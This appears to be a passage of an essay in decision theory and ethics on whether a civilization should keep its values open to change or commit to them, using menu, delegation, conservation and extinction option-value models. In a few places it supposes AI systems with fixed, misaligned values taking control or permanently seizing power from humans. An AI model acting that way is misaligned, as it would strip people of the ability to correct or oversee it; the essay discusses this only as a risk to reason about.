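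Sadowski (2013) points out in *Contingent preference for flexibility* that the standard representations can't separate tastes from beliefs about them. A one-in-ten chance of caring a great deal about fish adds as much to the value of a menu as a one-in-five chance of caring half as much. Barberà and Grodal, in *Preference for Flexibility and the Opportunities of Choice*, get essentially Kreps's result from a different worry. Their decision-maker knows what she likes but not which alternatives will still be available when she chooses, like a diner who fears that the kitchen will run out. Gorno and Natenzon show in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* that a preference for larger menus is also consistent with extreme pessimism about one's own future tastes.

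A society's preference for keeping options open is therefore poor evidence that it expects its values to change. More importantly, Kreps's theorem describes people who already prefer flexibility and doesn't show that anyone should. Some people prefer smaller menus, for example because they fear temptation, and Dekel and colleagues extend the model to include them. The case for flexibility has to come from the probabilities and the costs.

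### What the larger menu costs

Social contract theorists look for rules that people with different aims could all accept. The economist James Buchanan proposed that people will agree on decent general rules while they don't know what position they will occupy under them. But people soon find out, and the rich then lose their reason to insure against being poor. A recent argument is that uncertainty about what one will come to care about lasts longer, so it may be a better foundation for agreement.

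Suppose a person must choose between two incompatible courses, m and f. She prefers m today, but with probability p she will prefer f when the time comes. If she commits to m and then wants f, she loses γ. If she commits to f and then wants m, she loses δ. She can instead keep both options open, but she then loses k whichever she ends up preferring, as when a restaurant that serves everything charges more or cooks less well.

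Compared with getting what she wants for free, committing to m costs her pγ on average, committing to f costs (1 − p)δ, and keeping both costs k. Flexibility is therefore best when pγ > k and (1 − p)δ > k, or equivalently when p lies between k/γ and 1 − k/δ. With γ = δ = 10 and k = 2, the average losses are:

| Probability p of coming to prefer f | Commit to m | Commit to f | Keep both |
|---|---|---|---|
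| 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 2 |

So keeping both options open is better for any p between 0.2 and 0.8. Below 0.2, she is confident enough in her present outlook to commit to it. Above 0.8, she should commit to f even though she doesn't want it yet, because she is nearly sure that she will. If keeping both options open lowered her payoff by more than 5, no value of p would justify it.

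The stakes matter as much as the probability. If being stuck with m would mean a loss of 100 instead of 10, even a 3 percent chance that she will come to prefer f is enough to rule out committing to m. Advocates of open values will say that the loss is similarly large for a civilization stuck with unwanted values for a million years, and they may be right. But k is also larger for a civilization, because it includes whatever the best fixed set of values would have achieved in the meantime and any harm people do to each other while the choice remains open.

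The argument appeals to contract theorists because people who disagree now may both gain from keeping more options open. Suppose a homeowner wants to preserve her neighborhood and a campaigner wants more housing. If both are certain that their preferences will never change, no rule satisfies both. But the homeowner may one day want somewhere affordable for her children, and the campaigner may come to value a quiet street. Each then has some reason to accept building permits that cover a limited area and expire after a fixed time unless renewed. The town can't easily undo what has already been built, but it can still stop permitting new buildings.

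### Which future wants count

On this account, a person has reason to make sacrifices for a possible future outlook only if it meets two conditions. She must be able to recognize it as her own under some value she already holds, and there must be a realistic way for her to come to hold it.

A person can recognize an outlook without endorsing it or being able to imagine enjoying it. People without children can't know what being a parent will be like, as the philosopher L.A. Paul has argued, and the experience may change what they care about most. But they can still see parenthood as a form of love or devotion, which they already value. Someone could recognize a religious vocation or a life spent on difficult music in the same way.

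The second test excludes options that a person could not actually take up. Someone in middle age may see medicine as a form of service and wish she had gone into it, but keeping that career open does nothing for her if the training would outlast her working life. It would be unfair to judge whether she could reach it only by current rules, since those may be what blocks her. The career counts as reachable if a shorter course for older entrants would be cheap and many people would use it, but not if opening the route would take a reform that others have good reason to refuse.

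Values wholly alien to ours fail the first test. If people a thousand years from now will care about something that no one alive could fit under any present value, prudence gives us no reason to sacrifice anything for their freedom to pursue it. An obvious reply, drawing on the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that prudence should follow psychological continuity, so I should care about any later self connected to me by memory and character, however strange that self's values. But if the chain of connections is thin enough, it leads to people who are strangers in every respect that matters to me. Caring about them is altruism, which the argument was supposed to work without.

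The exclusion rules out less than it seems to, because values usually change gradually. Suppose each generation can recognize the outlook of the next but not that of the one after. If each keeps open only what it recognizes, the last generation may still hold values that the first could not have understood, even though every generation applied the test. But the first generation can't count that distant result as a benefit of its own caution. It has a reason to keep the next change possible, but prudence alone gives it no reason to care where the series of changes leads.

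Some options also can't be assessed in advance because nobody has thought of them yet. A diner, for example, may find a dish on the menu that she prefers to everything she had in mind. People can't consent in advance to options they can't describe, but they can agree to rules for how new ways of living appear, how others try them, and how everyone can withdraw from them. This is one way to justify freedom of inquiry and association. Suppose a new option has probability q of being recognizable and reachable for someone, that it would then be worth U to her, and that a trial would mean a loss of k. She should allow the trial if qU is at least k. With q = 0.1 and U = 50, she should accept any trial with a loss of up to 5. This calculation assumes that the trial can be ended with little further loss. A one-time replacement of human values can't be a trial in this sense, because nobody could withdraw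 from it.

This argument concerns people who are alive to make the agreement. It extends to their children and students, whose lives they care about, and to projects that make sense only if others continue them. Generations who don't exist yet can't take part, and even a prudent agreement may close off things that only they would want. Counting those wants requires assuming that present evaluators care about satisfying them for their own sake.

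### Leaving a resource to people with other tastes

In *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998) consider a planner who wants to respect the preferences of later generations but doesn't know what they will be. Within a few decades, people in industrial countries had come to care much more about clean air and rain forests. Their descendants may care even more, or they may live in a more artificial world and be pleased with it.

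In the first version of the model, the resource is something like oil. There is a fixed stock, people get satisfaction u(c) from consuming it at rate c, and each extra unit adds less than the one before. At some unknown date, tastes change once and for all. Satisfaction becomes (1 + α)u(c) with probability q, or (1 − β)u(c) with probability 1 − q. The average factor is

Γ = q(1 + α) + (1 − q)(1 − β)

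If Γ = 1, so that a possible rise in enthusiasm exactly balances a possible fall, the best plan is the same as if the planner were certain that tastes would never change. If the date of the change is known, the planner should consume less at the start when Γ is above 1 and more when it is below 1.

A two-period version shows the size of the effect. Suppose there are 100 barrels of oil, satisfaction is the square root of the amount burned, and later people will enjoy oil either half as much as people do now or one and a half times as much. If the two are equally likely, the present generation should burn 50 barrels, just as it would if tastes were fixed, because only the expected change in enjoyment matters here. It should burn 39 if the chance of greater enjoyment is 0.75, and 64 if the chance is 0.25.

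Beltratti and colleagues explain this by attitudes to risk. Their planner dislikes uneven consumption but is risk-neutral about future tastes. Quasi-option value offers another explanation. Once the new tastes are known, the only remaining decision is how to spread the use of the oil over time, and the best schedule is the same whether users are enthusiastic or lukewarm. Learning the new tastes therefore changes no decision, so nothing is gained by keeping oil in order to act on that information.

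The second version adds satisfaction from the stock itself, v(S), as with a forest that people value standing as well as felled. It is now best to preserve some of the forest forever. If tastes don't change, a planner with discount rate r should stop felling at the stock where r·u′(0) = v′(S), the point at which a tree is worth as much left standing indefinitely as cut down. But later people may value the standing forest more or less than people do now, while their satisfaction from timber stays the same. Beltratti and colleagues found that, compared with a planner who is sure that tastes won't change, a planner facing this uncertainty preserves less forest if the chance that people will value it more is small, and more if that chance is large.

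Uncertainty about future preferences can favor either keeping an option open or using it now. Suppose felling a small wood is worth 10 today but only 8 later because of the delay. If tastes stay the same, the standing wood will be worth 10 to later people, so a planner who is sure of that has no reason to prefer either course. Now suppose the standing wood will be worth 15 to them with probability q and 5 otherwise. If it is worth 5, they will fell it and get 8. Keeping the wood is therefore worth 15q + 8(1 − q), which is more than 10 whenever q is above about 0.29. At q = 0.5, keeping it is worth 11.5, although the average worth of the standing wood is still 10. At q = 0.2, keeping it is worth 9.4, so the planner should fell the wood now.

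If later people turn out not to care about the wood, they can still fell it, which limits the loss from keeping it. Beltratti and colleagues suspected that this option favors conservation but could not prove it formally. They still concluded that option value is positive only if people believe later generations will care more on average. This condition is right for the oil but too strict for the wood. At q = 0.4, later people will value the standing wood at only 9 on average, less than people do today, yet keeping it is worth 10.8.

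*Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992), a Columbia University discussion paper, argues that uncertainty about future preferences can provide "powerful motives for conservation" and can sometimes have the same effect as a lower discount rate. In *Growth, Environment and Uncertain Future Preferences* (2004), Ayong Le Kama and Schubert object that Beltratti and colleagues count satisfaction from consumption and satisfaction from nature separately. Their own model assumes that people get more out of extra consumption when their surroundings are worse, and it lets the environment regenerate.

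In Ayong Le Kama and Schubert's model, a planner who expects people to care more about nature may have no reason to protect it more now. If the date of the change is known and distant, the planner should carry on almost as before and adjust only as the date approaches. If the date is unknown, the answer depends on the economy's prospects. A society with a poor environment and poor growth prospects may do best to be cautious, while one with good prospects may do best to consume heavily now, as insurance against later deprivation. They suggest that this could explain the response of many rich countries to global warming. When they return to valuing consumption and nature separately and adding the two, they recover the familiar result that the planner protects nature more exactly when expecting later people to care more about it.

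Uncertainty about future preferences therefore doesn't always favor preservation. It gives a reason to keep something if later people would use it differently depending on what they turn out to want, and if the gain from letting them do so exceeds the loss from waiting. Open values probably resemble the wood more than the oil. A society that leaves its values open can still adopt today's preferred values later, but it can't go back once it has fixed them.

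### When the choice also shapes the wants

The diner's booking doesn't change her appetite, and felling a wood is assumed not to change how much later people love woods. Value lock-in, however, fixes what people want. If a civilization settled on m and made sure that everyone afterward wanted m, the probability p of coming to prefer f would be zero. Nobody would suffer the loss γ, and the cost k would be saved. Under the menu model, a thorough lock-in therefore looks better than a partial one that leaves people wanting what they can't have.

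One reply is to set p at the chance that people would have changed if left alone. But the loss γ was the frustration of someone who wants f and can't get it, and the locked-in world contains no such person. Something else has to be bad about that world. A present evaluator might say that she values being able to change her mind, and would refuse a drug that made her permanently content with her current opinions. Many people would agree with her, but this is a value they hold now. For someone who doesn't share it, or cares more about the good m would do, uncertainty about future tastes is not by itself a reason to refuse the drug on behalf of people who would never miss what it took away. The same holds for a transfer of control to AI systems with fixed values. If no humans were left with frustrated wishes, the objection would have to be that those systems, or the people who built them, had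 got something wrong.

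## The case for committing to good values now

People who are confident in their present values can argue against leaving them open to change. Suppose a society has abolished torture and its members are sure they were right. They can either leave their successors free to bring torture back or find some way to rule it out for good. The freedom is worth nothing if the successors would never use it, and if they would, the result is torture, which the present society considers a loss. The freedom therefore seems to have no value in either case.

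As the valley example showed, leaving a choice open can be worth less than nothing if the people who later make it have different aims. To argue this way, someone only has to think that present values are better than whatever is likely to replace them, not that they are perfect.

### Plans that later selves overturn

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a man who makes the best possible plan for spending his money over time will stick to it if everything turns out as he expected. Usually he won't, because he gives less weight to pleasures the further off they are, and the weights change as the dates approach. For example, he might count anything he gets today in full and anything later at half. Offered 10 units of pleasure in 30 days or 15 in 31 days, he prefers the 15. On the thirtieth day the 10 counts in full and the 15 counts as 7.5,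 so he takes the 10, even though he has learned nothing new. Strotz showed that he will stick to such a plan when he reconsiders it only if he discounts all future dates at one constant rate.

A man who foresees that he will abandon his plan can precommit, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Strotz's examples include savings clubs that pay poor interest and his own choice to take his salary in twelve installments instead of nine. If the man can't precommit, he can only pick the best plan among those he will follow. Strotz called this consistent planning.

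Advocates of commitment can point to similar reversals in public life. A country may condemn conquest for decades and then come to favor it when a weak neighbor finds oil. If its people changed their minds because they stood to gain, and not because they learned something about the morality of conquest, there is no moral learning to protect. The earlier generation would then have been right to commit its successors to rejecting conquest.

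Strotz gave a good reply to this himself. He thought the puzzle was why people don't precommit far more often. He answered that they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, so they will also pay for options, and he called this consideration "of overwhelming importance". He also doubted that anyone could say which self should prevail. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the oldest controls the estate each year and then dies. The current head could set up an irrevocable trust, but no neutral standpoint gives his wishes more weight than the next brother's. Strotz thought that letting a man sell himself into bondage raised much the same ethical problem as letting a people vote itself into a dictatorship, and he left both unresolved.

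He suggested that people should be free to bind themselves as long as the commitment starts a couple of years later, because they judge fairly between two distant dates but badly between today and tomorrow. Similarly, a generation's commitment to certain values deserves more trust if that generation gains nothing from it in the near term. A torture ban does well on this test if the government that passes it has no prisoners it wants to torture. A ruling party that entrenches its own ideology does badly, as would a company that fixed the values of AI systems it expected to profit from.

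### Preferring a smaller menu

Kreps's diner, who didn't know what she would want, was never worse off with an extra dish on the menu. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe a woman who can be. In the morning she wants a vegetarian lunch, but she knows that by noon she will crave a hamburger. She would rather go to a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers. They represent the value of a menu A to her by

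U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

where u is how good a dish is by her morning judgment and v is how tempting it is. Suppose the vegetarian meal has u = 10 and v = 0, while the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 4. The vegetarian meal alone is worth 10 and the hamburger alone is worth 4. With both on the menu she still orders the vegetarian meal, since 10 + 0 is more than 4 + 4, but the menu is worth only 10 − 4 = 6 because resisting the hamburger takes effort. If the hamburger's pull rose above 6, she would give in and the longer menu would be worth 4.

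Closing an option can be a gain even if nobody would ever have used it. A minority whose rights depend on the next election has reason to worry about the result, and to spend money and effort on winning, even if its rights survive every time. A permanent guarantee would spare it the worry, expense and effort. This benefit strengthens the case for commitment, because the option-value calculations leave it out by counting an unused option as harmless.

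In Strotz's account, the later self has different preferences and loses when the earlier self removes an option, so the removal is never a clear gain for the person as a whole. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that their diner has the same preferences throughout and is clearly better off without the temptation. Which account suits a civilization depends on how later people would regard their own change of values. Citizens who supported a cruel war and were later ashamed of it resemble the diner. Sincere converts to a new religion are closer to Strotz's later self, because they would see the old outlook as the mistake and resent having the new one removed.

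Defenders of revision can also object that the present is unlike the diner's morning. She judges well at breakfast because she isn't hungry, but the people who would fix a civilization's values have their own interests and resentments, and it is tempting to believe that one's own generation has finally got things right.

### A successor who knows more but aims elsewhere

Most later decision-makers will probably know things that present evaluators don't, but they will also want somewhat different things. Economists' standard model of this situation comes from Bengt Holmström's work on when a boss should let a better-informed subordinate decide. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) explains it clearly.

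By the present evaluators' standards, the best choice is a number that depends on a fact they don't know. They know the number's average and its variance σ², which measures how far it tends to lie from the average. Their loss is the squared distance between the choice made and the best one. If they fix the choice now, they should pick the average, and their expected loss is σ². If they leave the choice open, a successor who knows the fact will choose, but will aim for a number that differs from the best one by b, so the loss is b². They should leave the choice open only if b² is less than σ².

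With σ = 3, fixing the choice means an expected loss of 9. Leaving the successor free means a loss of 4 if b = 2 and 16 if b = 4, so freedom is worth 5 in the first case and −7 in the second, even though the successor knows exactly as much in both. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, similarly found that bosses who could instead ask a subordinate for advice do better to hand over control, unless the conflict of aims is too large relative to their own uncertainty. People choosing for the distant future can't ask their successors for advice, so they can only fix the choice or leave it to them.

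Values that drift far enough in no particular direction do as much damage as values that decline, so an advocate of commitment doesn't need to predict decline. If successors are equally likely to aim 4 too high or 4 too low, their average error is zero but the expected loss is still 16. Successors may also remain partly ignorant. If they learn only enough to reduce the variance from 9 to 4, then with b = 2 the loss from leaving them free is 4 + 4 = 8, barely better than the loss of 9 from fixing the choice.

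One reply is that σ may be very large. If Williams is right that every society, including ours, is probably committing some unrecognized catastrophe, the best choice could be far from the present estimate. Bias is also hard to measure. If successors choose something 5 units away from what present evaluators would have chosen, the difference could come from knowledge, bias or both. People who are sure that b is large have often just assumed that the disagreement is bias.

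The answer can also change if nobody trusts the probabilities. Suppose the best choice could lie anywhere from 0 to 10 and successors aim 4 too high. If every value is equally likely, fixing the choice at 5 loses about 8.3 on average (the variance), while complete freedom loses 16. But the fixed choice could be off by 5 and lose 25, while complete freedom never loses more than 16. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, study someone who wants to minimize the worst possible loss. If that person has to pick one definite rule, complete freedom is best as long as the bias is no more than half the range, which is 5 here. Above that, it is best to allow no freedom. They found that rules with an element of chance do better still. The best of these rules always allow a default choice but forbid small departures from it, so successors leave it only when the facts justify a large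 change.

Someone who does trust the probabilities needn't choose between complete freedom and none. In Holmström's model, the boss does best to let the subordinate choose freely up to a cap. With the best choice equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, the cap should be 10 − b:

| Rule | Expected loss if b = 2 | Expected loss if b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the choice at 5 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Leave successors entirely free | 4.0 | 16.0 |
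| Leave them free up to a cap of 10 − b | 2.9 | 7.5 |

In both columns, the cap does better than complete freedom or no freedom. With b = 4, complete freedom is much worse than none, but some freedom is still worth allowing. The present evaluators should fix the choice outright only when b reaches 5. Expecting successors to have bad values is therefore usually a reason to restrict them, but only a severe bias justifies deciding everything in advance.

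A cap is enough only if the direction of the bias is known. Laussel and Long (2019) consider voters who write a constitution without knowing which way a future politician will lean. The voters should set both a floor and a cap on policy and leave the politician free in between. The range should be wider if they are less certain about the state of the world, and narrower if they are less certain about the politician's bias.

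All these results assume that the bias is the same in every state. *Random Cap* (2026) notes that this is a more serious restriction than the assumption of squared losses, which mainly makes the mathematics manageable. It is surely false for values. People a century from now may be far better judges than we are of how to treat animals, but worse judges of when to go to war. That favors committing to values on some subjects and leaving others open to change.

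Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion about AI systems in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. Handing over every decision to a system requires a near-perfect match of values, even if the system knows far more than people do, but handing over particular kinds of decision can be sensible despite a considerable mismatch if the system is accurate enough or can do things that people can't. A one-time replacement of human values with those of AI systems hands over every decision at once, so it needs either that near-perfect match or a strong argument that things would still go well on average. Leaving human successors free to decide everything has the same requirement, but they would leave the choice open in turn, so a mistake in trusting them is easier to correct.

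### A minimum that nobody can lower

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, worked out the best partial commitment for a person who expects both useful new information and temptation. She will have a sum of money to divide between immediate spending, c, and saving for later, k. Her need for immediate spending, θ, averages 1, but she will learn its value only when it's time to choose. Beforehand, she wants to maximize θU(c) + W(k), where U and W are her satisfaction from spending in each period. When she chooses, she will instead maximize θU(c) + βW(k), with β below 1, so she will undervalue the future. A lower β means a stronger temptation. She can rule out some choices in advance, but she can't write a rule that depends on θ, because nobody else can check it.

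She should leave everything open if she faces no temptation, and settle everything in advance if she faces temptation but already knows her needs. Amador and colleagues found that when she faces both temptation and uncertainty about her needs, the best rule always includes a minimum level of saving. For example, if β = 0.8, a tempted person with need θ spends as much as an untempted person with need θ/0.8. If real needs never exceed 1.5, anyone whose need is above 1.2 will want to spend more than any real need could justify. Letting these people choose among high levels of spending has no benefit, so the best rule holds them all to the same amount. The minimum should also constrain people whose needs are somewhat below 1.2.

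Suppose needs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 and satisfaction is the logarithm of the amount spent. With β = 0.8, she should force herself to save at least 44 percent of the money. This minimum binds whenever her need is above 1, which is half the time. With β = 0.6, the minimum rises to 48 percent and binds about 86 percent of the time. With β = 0.5, she should fix her saving at 50 percent, leaving herself no choice.

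In this example, the best rule is just the minimum. That holds in general if larger needs don't become rare too quickly. With β = 0.8, a need that is 1 percent larger must be no more than about 6 percent less common, over the range where she is still free to choose. If the condition fails, no simple minimum is best. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of the other results and showed that the best rule sometimes has to destroy some of the person's money as a penalty, even when her need is at its highest. Their earlier working paper, *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties* (2012), traces the error to an implicit assumption that people always withdraw something in every period. A minimum may therefore need penalties attached.

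Amador and colleagues point out that only the disagreement matters, not whether it is within one person or between several. They apply the model to governments that overvalue public spending and to parents who value schooling more than their children do. It extends easily to generations that disagree about values, where the counterpart of minimum saving is a fixed set of minimum protections. These would rule out whatever present evaluators think no discovery could justify, such as slavery or torture, and leave people free to change their minds about everything else. If the evaluators are right about what to rule out, the protections would prevent a great deal of harm and hardly limit moral learning.

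This seems to me the most defensible kind of commitment, but it assumes a limit to what later people could have good reason to want. In a footnote, Amador and colleagues consider needs with no upper bound, where each doubling of θ makes needs at least that large rarer by a constant factor. With β = 0.8, the best rule allows complete freedom if that factor is below 32 and no freedom if it is 32 or more. Without a limit, then, the choice between commitment and freedom depends on how common very strong reasons are, and nobody has data on that for moral reasons. Defenders of revision will say that the history of ethics is full of conclusions that earlier people thought no argument could support.

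Confidence about what belongs in the floor is also a poor guide. The Corwin Amendment would have laid a floor that protected slavery. A floor that protected only individuals would be safer, since there are fewer known examples of societies that came to regret such protections. But people disagree about who counts as an individual, and a floor that named only human beings might one day obstruct protections for other beings.

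### Germany's unamendable clause

Germany's Basic Law can show how such a floor works. Adopted in 1949 after the Nazi dictatorship, it allows amendments by two-thirds majorities in both legislative chambers. But Article 79(3), often called the eternity clause, forbids any amendment that affects the principles laid down in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. It also protects the division of the country into states and their part in making federal laws. These limits bind any majority while the Basic Law remains in force.

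Much has changed above this floor. In 1993, for example, parliament sharply restricted the constitutional right to asylum, and the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the amendment three years later. People's understanding of the fixed principles has changed too. In 1957 the same court upheld criminal penalties for sex between men. Parliament repealed the last special provision against it only in 1994, without needing to amend the clause on human dignity.

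Advocates of commitment can say that the fixed principles in Germany's Basic Law left room for moral learning. Defenders of revision can answer that they did so because the wording was vague and judges could reinterpret it, which also means that later judges could weaken the protection without amending a word. Removing the principles would be very hard but possible, because Article 146 provides for the Basic Law to lapse when the German people freely adopt a new constitution, though lawyers disagree about whether the principles would limit the new one. The commitment would be much stronger if AI systems enforced the same words and nobody could reinterpret the words or replace the systems. Germany's experience would be weak evidence about whether such a commitment was wise.

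### Generations that each undervalue the next

So far the successors have been a single later decision-maker, but a civilization that keeps its values open has to pass the choice through many generations. *Optimal Conservation Policy Under Imperfect Intergenerational Altruism* (Di Corato, 2011) models how this affects option value. Three generations in turn control a forest. The standing forest provides benefits that vary unpredictably from year to year, while clearing it yields a fixed sum once and can't be undone. Every generation discounts the future at the same annual rate, but it also multiplies the value of everything that happens after its own death by a weight β. If β is 1, it cares about its successors as much as about itself, and if β is below 1, it cares less.

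Suppose clearing the forest yields 1,000, the discount rate is 4 percent, and the yearly benefits have no trend but a volatility of 20 percent. A planner who ignored option value would clear the forest once the benefits fell below 40 a year, the interest on 1,000. Di Corato's equations then give these results for generations that last 25 years on average:

| Who decides | Clears the forest when yearly benefits fall to |
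|---|---|
| A generation that counts its successors in full (β = 1) | 20.0 |
| A generation that counts them at half (β = 0.5) and wrongly expects them to follow its wishes | 30.6 |
| A generation that counts them at half and foresees what they will do | 31.1 |

Because of option value, a fully altruistic generation waits to clear the forest until the benefits of preserving it have fallen to half the break-even level. A generation that undervalues the next one is about half as cautious. Harvest comes earliest when the present generation also foresees that its successors will clear the forest sooner than it would like, because this makes a standing forest worth less to it. In this example, though, foresight makes very little difference, and almost all the damage comes from neglecting later generations.

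Advocates of commitment conclude that option value is overstated when it is calculated for a single patient planner. The option to revise values is worth less if the people who inherit it will each use it partly for their own convenience. People today who expect this have less reason to make sacrifices to preserve the option.

In Di Corato's model, the irreversible act that comes too early is clearing the forest, which corresponds to fixing values for good. The generation that clears it collects the proceeds and leaves the loss to others. A generation that hurries to settle the world's values because it doesn't trust its successors to choose well may be behaving like Di Corato's harvesters. He also shows that all the generations would do better under the fully altruistic policy, but that they can't reach it without some means of commitment, which his model rules out. That commitment would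 be to leave the forest standing, so someone who wants values to stay open to change can accept the need to bind successors, as long as the binding rules prevent lock-in. But Di Corato writes that even this commitment would be a dictatorship of the present generation over later ones, and that the present generation would in any case have limited control over what they did.

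## The objection that the option is worth least in bad futures

People who inherit an option may be unable or unwilling to use it. Several writers argue that this is most likely in the futures where a change of course would do the most good. Futures tend to go badly because the people in charge are selfish, deluded or unable to cooperate, and such people are also bad at changing course.

Critics first raised the objection against the use of option value as a reason to prevent human extinction. Someone who doubts that the future will contain more good than bad could still want humanity to survive, because our descendants will know more and can always choose extinction, which nobody can reverse. Bostrom makes a version of this argument from uncertainty about ultimate aims. MacAskill wrote in his thesis that if humanity survives, "we always have the option of letting ourselves go extinct", though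 he thought greatly reducing the population might be more realistic.

### Which chance matters

Suppose half of all possible futures are worth +80 by present standards and the other half −100. Changing course, for example by giving up the settlement of space or letting civilization end, would make any of them worth 0. If nobody ever changes course, the expected value is −10. If people change course in all of the bad futures and none of the good ones, the expected value rises to 40, so the option is worth 50. If the people in the bad futures can't or won't change course, the expected value stays at −10 and the option is worth nothing, however wise the people in the good futures are.

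It is therefore a mistake to ask how likely our descendants are to be wise and capable in general. Suppose they are able and willing to correct a bad future in 60 percent of cases. The value of the option depends on which cases those are:

| Where people would change course if they should | Share of bad futures corrected | Expected value | Worth of the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| In all futures | 100% | 40 | 50 |
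| In 60 percent of futures, good and bad alike | 60% | 20 | 30 |
| In 60 percent of futures, including every good one | 20% | 0 | 10 |
| In the good futures only | 0% | −10 | 0 |

People may also change course when they shouldn't. If they correct a share b of the bad futures and wrongly abandon a share a of the good ones, the option is worth 50b − 40a. If b is zero and a is 10 percent, it is worth −4. Fisher and Hanemann's proof that quasi-option value can't be negative doesn't cover successors with different goals.

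The same point changes MacAskill's calculation about 300 years of moral research, which assumed that humanity would end itself unless it learned that new lives were good. Suppose instead that people are certain to learn the answer but might carry on regardless. Waiting is then better than immediate extinction only if the chance that they would stop after learning the answer is bad is above 75 percent, and very few people would put it that high.

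### Why the able and willing are in the wrong futures

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, ask whether people should leave the decision about settling space to their descendants. Descendants could have better values, a better idea of what settlement would be like, or more willingness and ability to act on moral reasons. Small improvements would not be enough, however, because staying at home for moral reasons would require them to resist strong economic incentives and make sure that no single group left without the others. People who could do that would probably also settle space fairly decently, so they have little need of the option. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm to come from futures under indifferent or malicious agents, such as AI systems with goals unlike ours, and these agents would make worse decisions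 than people today.

They think indifference is much more likely than malice. Few agents will want exactly the opposite of what we do, because there are so many possible things to want, but agents can do enormous harm as a side effect of wanting something else. For example, people developed factory farming to get meat, not to hurt animals. People who gain from a harm they don't care about have no reason to use an option to end it.

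In a footnote, Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with invented numbers. The future is equally likely to be under good actors or indifferent ones, and present evaluators are equally likely to conclude, after ideal reflection, that preventing suffering is what matters most or that happiness matters too. The good actors would reach the same conclusion. Without the option, settling space is worth:

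| Correct moral view | Indifferent actors | Good actors |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing suffering matters most | −100 | −10 |
| Happiness matters too | −5 | 100 |

With the option, good actors who found that suffering mattered most would stay at home, which turns the −10 into 0. This raises the average over the four cases from −3.75 to −1.25, a gain of 2.5. If the indifferent actors also stayed at home, the average would be 25. Good actors alone therefore achieve less than a tenth of the option's potential value.

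Brauner and Grosse-Holz call the option value small in their summary and "probably fairly moderate" in their discussion. In their model, the value of the future has a 90 percent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, and the option is worth 0.07. If those values follow a bell curve centered on zero, an option that people always used correctly would be worth about 0.22, so the objection would leave about a third of the value. But the inputs are guesses, so that fraction is unreliable.

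Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*, sorts future versions of humanity by two questions: whether they are able to change the course of the future, and whether they would be motivated to if it looked bad. Ability includes coordination as well as technical power. He uses one table to show where option value exists and another to show where to expect bad futures. His argument amounts to this:

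| | Motivated to change course | Not motivated |
|---|---|---|
| **Able** | Option value, but the future is probably good anyway | No option value, because humanity is powerful but unwise |
| **Unable** | No option value, because people can't coordinate | No option value, for both reasons |

Most of the futures people worry about are in the three cells without option value. In the remaining cell, humanity is wise, powerful and coordinated, and would rarely need to consider ending itself. Rozendal allows for some exceptions. A wise humanity might have good reason to think the universe would be better without it, or a small group of altruists might be able to end a terrible civilization without risking something worse. But extinction would be their best choice only if they couldn't improve the future otherwise, and a small group with that power could also end a very good civilization.

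He also doubts that waiting would settle the moral question. In population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes with different numbers of people, every known theory has implications that many ethicists find unacceptable, and he expects no resolution soon. This objection is weaker against a plan that allows centuries for research than against one that needs an answer in a few decades.

### The point of no return

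Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, considers people whose main concern is to prevent suffering and other bad things. They have some reason to think human extinction would not be the worst outcome. Others have argued that these people should make preventing extinction a top priority if they give even a 1 to 20 percent chance to views on which a flourishing future matters greatly, because their descendants could still decide against settling space.

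Gloor thinks this gives far too much weight to option value. He says option value ensures that people act on a concern for suffering "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed", when careful and altruistic thinkers control the future. He doesn't think that outcome is the most likely one. He expects most suffering to come from futures where events pass a point of no return by accident and compassionate people lose control.

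Anthony DiGiovanni describes two ways this could happen, in a passage quoted in the forum post *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* (2023). If people settle distant stars before they have reflected together for long enough, the distances between the resulting civilizations could make coordination almost impossible. Or AI systems could permanently take power from humans. In both cases, later people might recognize the mistake but be unable to correct it.

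The post collects this passage with others from Gloor and from Brauner and Grosse-Holz, and adds a rhetorical question: if the inhabitants of a terrible world had the ability and motivation to reflect carefully and end it, why would it be so terrible? In some cases, the question has an answer. Conscientious people could cause terrible suffering because they were wrong about which beings can suffer, then stop when they found out. A world could also be terrible because of its past rulers but have better ones now. The objection is strongest when harm comes from selfishness or loss of control, and much weaker when it comes from honest error.

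None of these critics recommends letting humanity die out. The post recommends putting some effort into making the future better if humanity survives. Gloor tells people who share his concerns not to increase the risk of extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think reducing the risk is good on most of the moral views they consider, for reasons that have little to do with option value. One is that if humanity died out, another species or an AI system might settle space and do worse. The value of 0 for extinction in the worked example may therefore be too high, which would make the option to change course by going extinct less valuable even to people able to use it.

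### Whose option it is

A commenter on the post argues that option value works best "when I specifically am the one whose options are being kept open". Even a single person may become selfish or lose her ideals, but humanity is a different agent from any one of us. Someone who makes sacrifices to keep humanity's options open gives the choice to people who may use it in ways she finds appalling.

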